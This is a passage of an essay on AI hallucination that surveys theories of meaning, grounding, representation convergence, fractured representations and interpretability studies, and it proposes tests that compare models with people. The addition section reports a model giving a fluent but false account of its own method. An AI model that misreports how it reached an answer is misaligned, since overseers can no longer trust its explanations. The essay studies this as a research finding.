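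Each claim predicts a different pattern of errors. Suppose a model writes a story in which a penguin flies. If the cause is content, perhaps because text so often links birds with flying, the model should also answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If the cause is format, the model may answer no, but further training on such questions shouldn't improve its stories, because it learned about penguins separately in each setting. If the cause is access, the model should answer no, and a hint or time to think should be enough for it to avoid the error in the story.

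### Meaning as relations among signs

The idea that language has content of its own, apart from the world, is much older than language models. Ferdinand de Saussure, the founder of structural linguistics, held that a word gets its value from its contrasts with other words. The French "mouton" can mean the animal or its meat, but English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, so "sheep" and "mouton" differ in value. A word's position in a latent space also matters only in relation to other positions. In *Language Machines* (2025), the literary scholar Leif Weatherby argues that language is cultural and poetic first and refers to things only later, and that language models capture it before it refers to things.

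On a structuralist reading, a hallucination is ordinary language that nobody has checked against the world. The essay *What Large Language Models Know* (*Critical AI*, 2024) is harsher. It argues that factual errors result directly from the models' design, because word embeddings come from distributional semantics, which leaves out the connection between words and things. It adds that even a model's true statements are accidental, because nothing in the model justifies them.

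Distributional semantics helps explain why a wrong answer is often the right kind of thing, such as Lyon instead of Paris. But the absence of reference can't explain why models reliably name the capital of France yet get an obscure birthplace wrong. The essay also notes that human feedback has made factual errors less common, so the design can't determine how often they occur. It describes models as starting from pretrained embeddings such as GloVe, whereas current models learn their embeddings along with their other weights.

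### Can training connect a vector to the world?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a vector inside a model could be about anything outside it. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, the vector's connection to the thing it represents, as the most important. They think this connection depends on the causal history of the model's internal state, and that a model trained only on text can therefore have it.

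Mollo and Millière's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Suppose raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because they know which city is Australia's capital. Their ratings change the model's weights, so a fact about Australia helped shape the state that produces "Canberra". If the raters thought the capital was Sydney, their ratings would push the model towards "Sydney". Mollo and Millière also think that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

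Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding also does little to explain hallucination. A faulty fuel gauge is still about the fuel, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has to be about Australia to be false. If Mollo and Millière are right, a model's false statements can be grounded too, and if they are wrong, its correct statements aren't grounded either.

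### Hallucination as a view of the latent space

Some people don't regard hallucination as a fault. According to Futurism, Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, tweeted that language models don't hallucinate and are "just windows into alternate realities in the latent space". The artist Trevor Paglen has explored the latent space of computer vision since 2017 in a series called *Adversarially Evolved Hallucinations*. In its description of a book about the series, Penguin Random House calls hallucination central to how AI produces images. In an essay in the book, Anthony Downey proposes that generative models estrange us from the present and the future.

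This view makes good sense for art. A picture can't be false if nobody presents it as a record of something, and an odd one can reveal what a network has learned, as the arms attached to the dumbbells in *Inceptionism* did. But correct answers come from the latent space too, so the window metaphor doesn't explain why some answers are false. An alternate reality would also have to be consistent, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. One reply that Futurism quotes says, more accurately, that language models perceive their training data, not reality.

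### Do models converge on one arrangement?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on text and networks trained on images grow more alike as they improve, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world. If a model's arrangement depended mainly on the quirks of its training data, the two kinds of network should have little in common. The name likens text and images to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

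The researchers compared a language model with a vision model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the k closest pictures in the vision model and the k captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures. Suppose k is 2, and the vision model places a lemon nearest to a lime and a tennis ball, while the language model places it nearest to a lime and an orange. One of the two neighbours matches, so the lemon scores 0.5.

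Better language models generally had higher similarity scores with better vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled each other more. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and about a thousand pictures, that means the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

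They also prove a result about an idealised world. In it, a certain kind of training makes the similarity of two observations equal, apart from a constant, to

K(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If lemons appear in 1% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with a glass of iced tea, K for the two is log 20. If text and images each record every event without loss or ambiguity, K is the same in both, so models trained on either learn the same similarities. Colours provide some support for this, because the distances between colours that models learn from text roughly match those learned from images, and both resemble the distances people perceive.

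Huh and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may therefore become rarer as models grow, provided that the training data is diverse and loses little information. But real text leaves out most people's birthdays and repeats popular myths. They also acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", though more detailed captions did raise the score.

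Even perfect convergence of this kind wouldn't remove every cause of hallucination. K has the same form as the measure of association that Sun and colleagues used to explain false answers. *The Lion King* and Elton John really occur together, so an accurate model of what occurs together would still link them.

Later papers question how much convergence there is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extends the comparison from 1,024 pictures to a million. In a small collection, both models may place a beagle nearest to the only other dog, but in a large one they have to agree on which of thousands of dogs is closest. With more pictures, the link between a language model's ability and its score weakened. The overlap of about 1% was far above chance, but the paper describes it as "partial coarse agreement, not convergence".

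*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the theory predicts equal distances, while the score only counts which neighbours match. A lime could be very close to the lemon in one model and far from it in the other, and the score would still count a match if the lime were the lemon's nearest neighbour in both. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that convergence weakened as the test required distances to match more exactly, but that looser relations between items converged, even across the whole space. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the data used for the comparison probably affects the result, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

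Most of this evidence compares models with other models. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks also resemble activity in the brain, but models could still agree with each other in ways that people don't share. Typicality may be an example, since Shani and colleagues found that distances in many models poorly match people's typicality judgments.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

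Networks can also produce identical output but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents for the next generation from 15 candidates. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to copy the skull. They used the standard method of making many small corrections, and the copy looked the same as the original.

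Each neuron also has a value at every position, so the researchers could draw each neuron's values as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides matched from an early layer, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides didn't match until the final layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, varying one weight changed the height of the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

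A simpler picture shows how this can happen. Let x be the distance from the centre line, negative on the left and positive on the right, and suppose a network sets the brightness to w × e^(−x²), where w is a single weight. If w is 1, the brightness is 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Raising w to 1.2 makes it 0.93 on both sides, so the picture stays symmetrical. Another network could produce the same picture with separate weights for the left and right sides, but changing only one of them would make the picture asymmetrical.

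Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several separate pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should stay the same. They hypothesise that large language models have the same problem but leave open how much it contributes to hallucination.

Their evidence from large models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three trials. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

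These examples fit the prediction that a model with fractured knowledge succeeds in one setting and fails in another, but they have other explanations. Replacing words in a sentence is harder if the model also tries to keep the sentence grammatical, and pictures of human hands are much more common than pictures of apes' hands. The skull network also learned only one picture, so its training did little to encourage reuse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical.

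GPT-4 no longer made the mistake about the chickens. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage of the training data might hide the fracture without removing it. That is possible, but if wrong answers are evidence of fracture and right answers can conceal it, no set of answers could count against the hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two representations can match on everything researchers observe and still respond differently to an intervention. To test for fracture, researchers therefore have to change something inside the model, as Kumar and colleagues did when they changed the weights for the skull.

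Fracture is also compatible with the convergence that Huh and colleagues report. Comparing the two skull networks by their outputs would give a score of 1, because every pixel would have the same neighbours in both. The difference would show only in the earlier layers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example from inside a language model by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

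Kumar and colleagues cite the estimate as a sign of fracture, because the model relies on rules of thumb instead of one general procedure. But the combination is a sensible method, and people estimate too. The model's explanation is the more interesting result for hallucination, because it is a fluent but false account of what the model did. The model learned to describe addition from text written by people, and it apparently has no way to report the paths it used.

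People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the addition result with experiments on "choice blindness", in which people explain a choice they didn't make. So the model and a person may add by different methods but be similarly limited in what they can report.

The addition example also shows that a wrong answer reveals little about the method behind it. If the model's estimate were 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. A child who forgot to carry the 1 would also write 85. A sum that needs no carrying, such as 32 + 54, would distinguish the two methods. The child would still get 86, but a model that estimated 80 would answer 76.

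### A workspace for things the model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a more general study of what a model can report. The title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a workspace that many parts of the brain can use.

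The researchers read Claude's internal vectors with a new method, the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the model's current and later output, on average over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for each token, and moving an internal vector in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. The researchers call the combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the internal vectors.

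For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

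In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The effect depended on the task.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
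| Say whether another language interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model wrongly called the passage French but could still continue it in Spanish. The researchers had produced a hallucination about a text in the prompt while the right information remained elsewhere in the model. This is good evidence that a model can give a false answer because it fails to access information it has, at least when someone interferes with it. The format of the information also matters, because the model seems to have two representations of the language, one inside the J-space and one outside it.

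The researchers also suppressed Sonnet 4.5's ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for the words it was about to produce. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging sentiment, but much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions without answer options, summaries and multi-step questions. It still wrote ordinary text fluently, but where a prediction depended on the particular context, it tended to write what would be typical in general.

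That looks a lot like the errors in which a common association outweighs the deciding cue. It also resembles the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models can often choose an answer they can't recall. But suppressing the J-space removes many things at once, so these similarities don't show that ordinary hallucinations begin there. Researchers could look for the deciding cue in the J-space when a model gets an everyday question wrong. If the cue was missing, they could add it and see whether the model then answered correctly. They would also need to add unrelated words as a control.

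The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model connects them. This also limits its use for studying hallucination, because if a model confused two chemists, the lens might show both names and both birthplaces without showing which birthplace the model had assigned to whom. It also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and most people's full names take more than one token.

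Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, consider the finding a landmark. They discussed the work with one of its authors, Jack Lindsey, while it was still in progress, and some of the analyses were a response to their questions. They see several parallels with people, including the division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. They also list differences. The J-space seems to hold about six distinct ideas across the layers, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of particular events. (As Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out, the finding doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.)

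Language models' lack of memory for events may matter for hallucination. A person who is unsure of a fact can sometimes remember where they read it, or notice that they can't remember ever reading it. A language model normally has no such record of its training documents. In other respects, the workspace finding makes Claude's access to its own information look less different from a person's, since both seem to have information that guides what they do but that they can't always report.

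### What would count against "different organisation"?

Any two systems differ if examined closely enough, including two people or two copies of a model trained from different random weights. The claim that models organise knowledge differently from people can therefore explain hallucinations only if some possible result would count against it. Testing the claim requires comparing models with people, using the differences between people as the baseline.

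Xu and colleagues have already made such a comparison for content, using word ratings. Models differed from people more than people differed from each other, but mainly on questions about the senses and movement. This result counts against the claim that models have different content in general, but not against a narrower claim about bodily experience.

Researchers could test the format claim by teaching people and models the same invented facts in one setting and questioning them in another, to see how far the learning spreads. The reversal curse suggests that models would do worse, but people are not perfect at this either, and most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. If new facts spread equally far in both groups, the format claim would no longer help explain errors, even if the models' vectors looked nothing like anything in the brain.

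To test whether people and models access knowledge differently, researchers could give both groups the same questions with no help, with a hint, with a list of options, and with more time to think. The questions would have to be about facts that both groups had a chance to learn. If access differs, the same help should correct different errors in each group. If people and models improved on the same questions and by similar amounts, that would be evidence against a difference in access.

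A difference could pass all of these tests and still be unrelated to hallucination. To test for a connection, researchers could measure how much a model's organisation of each subject differs from people's, and check whether the model fabricates more about the subjects where they differ most. They would have to compare subjects that the training text mentions equally often, because if rarity alone predicted the fabrications, the difference in organisation would add nothing to the explanation.
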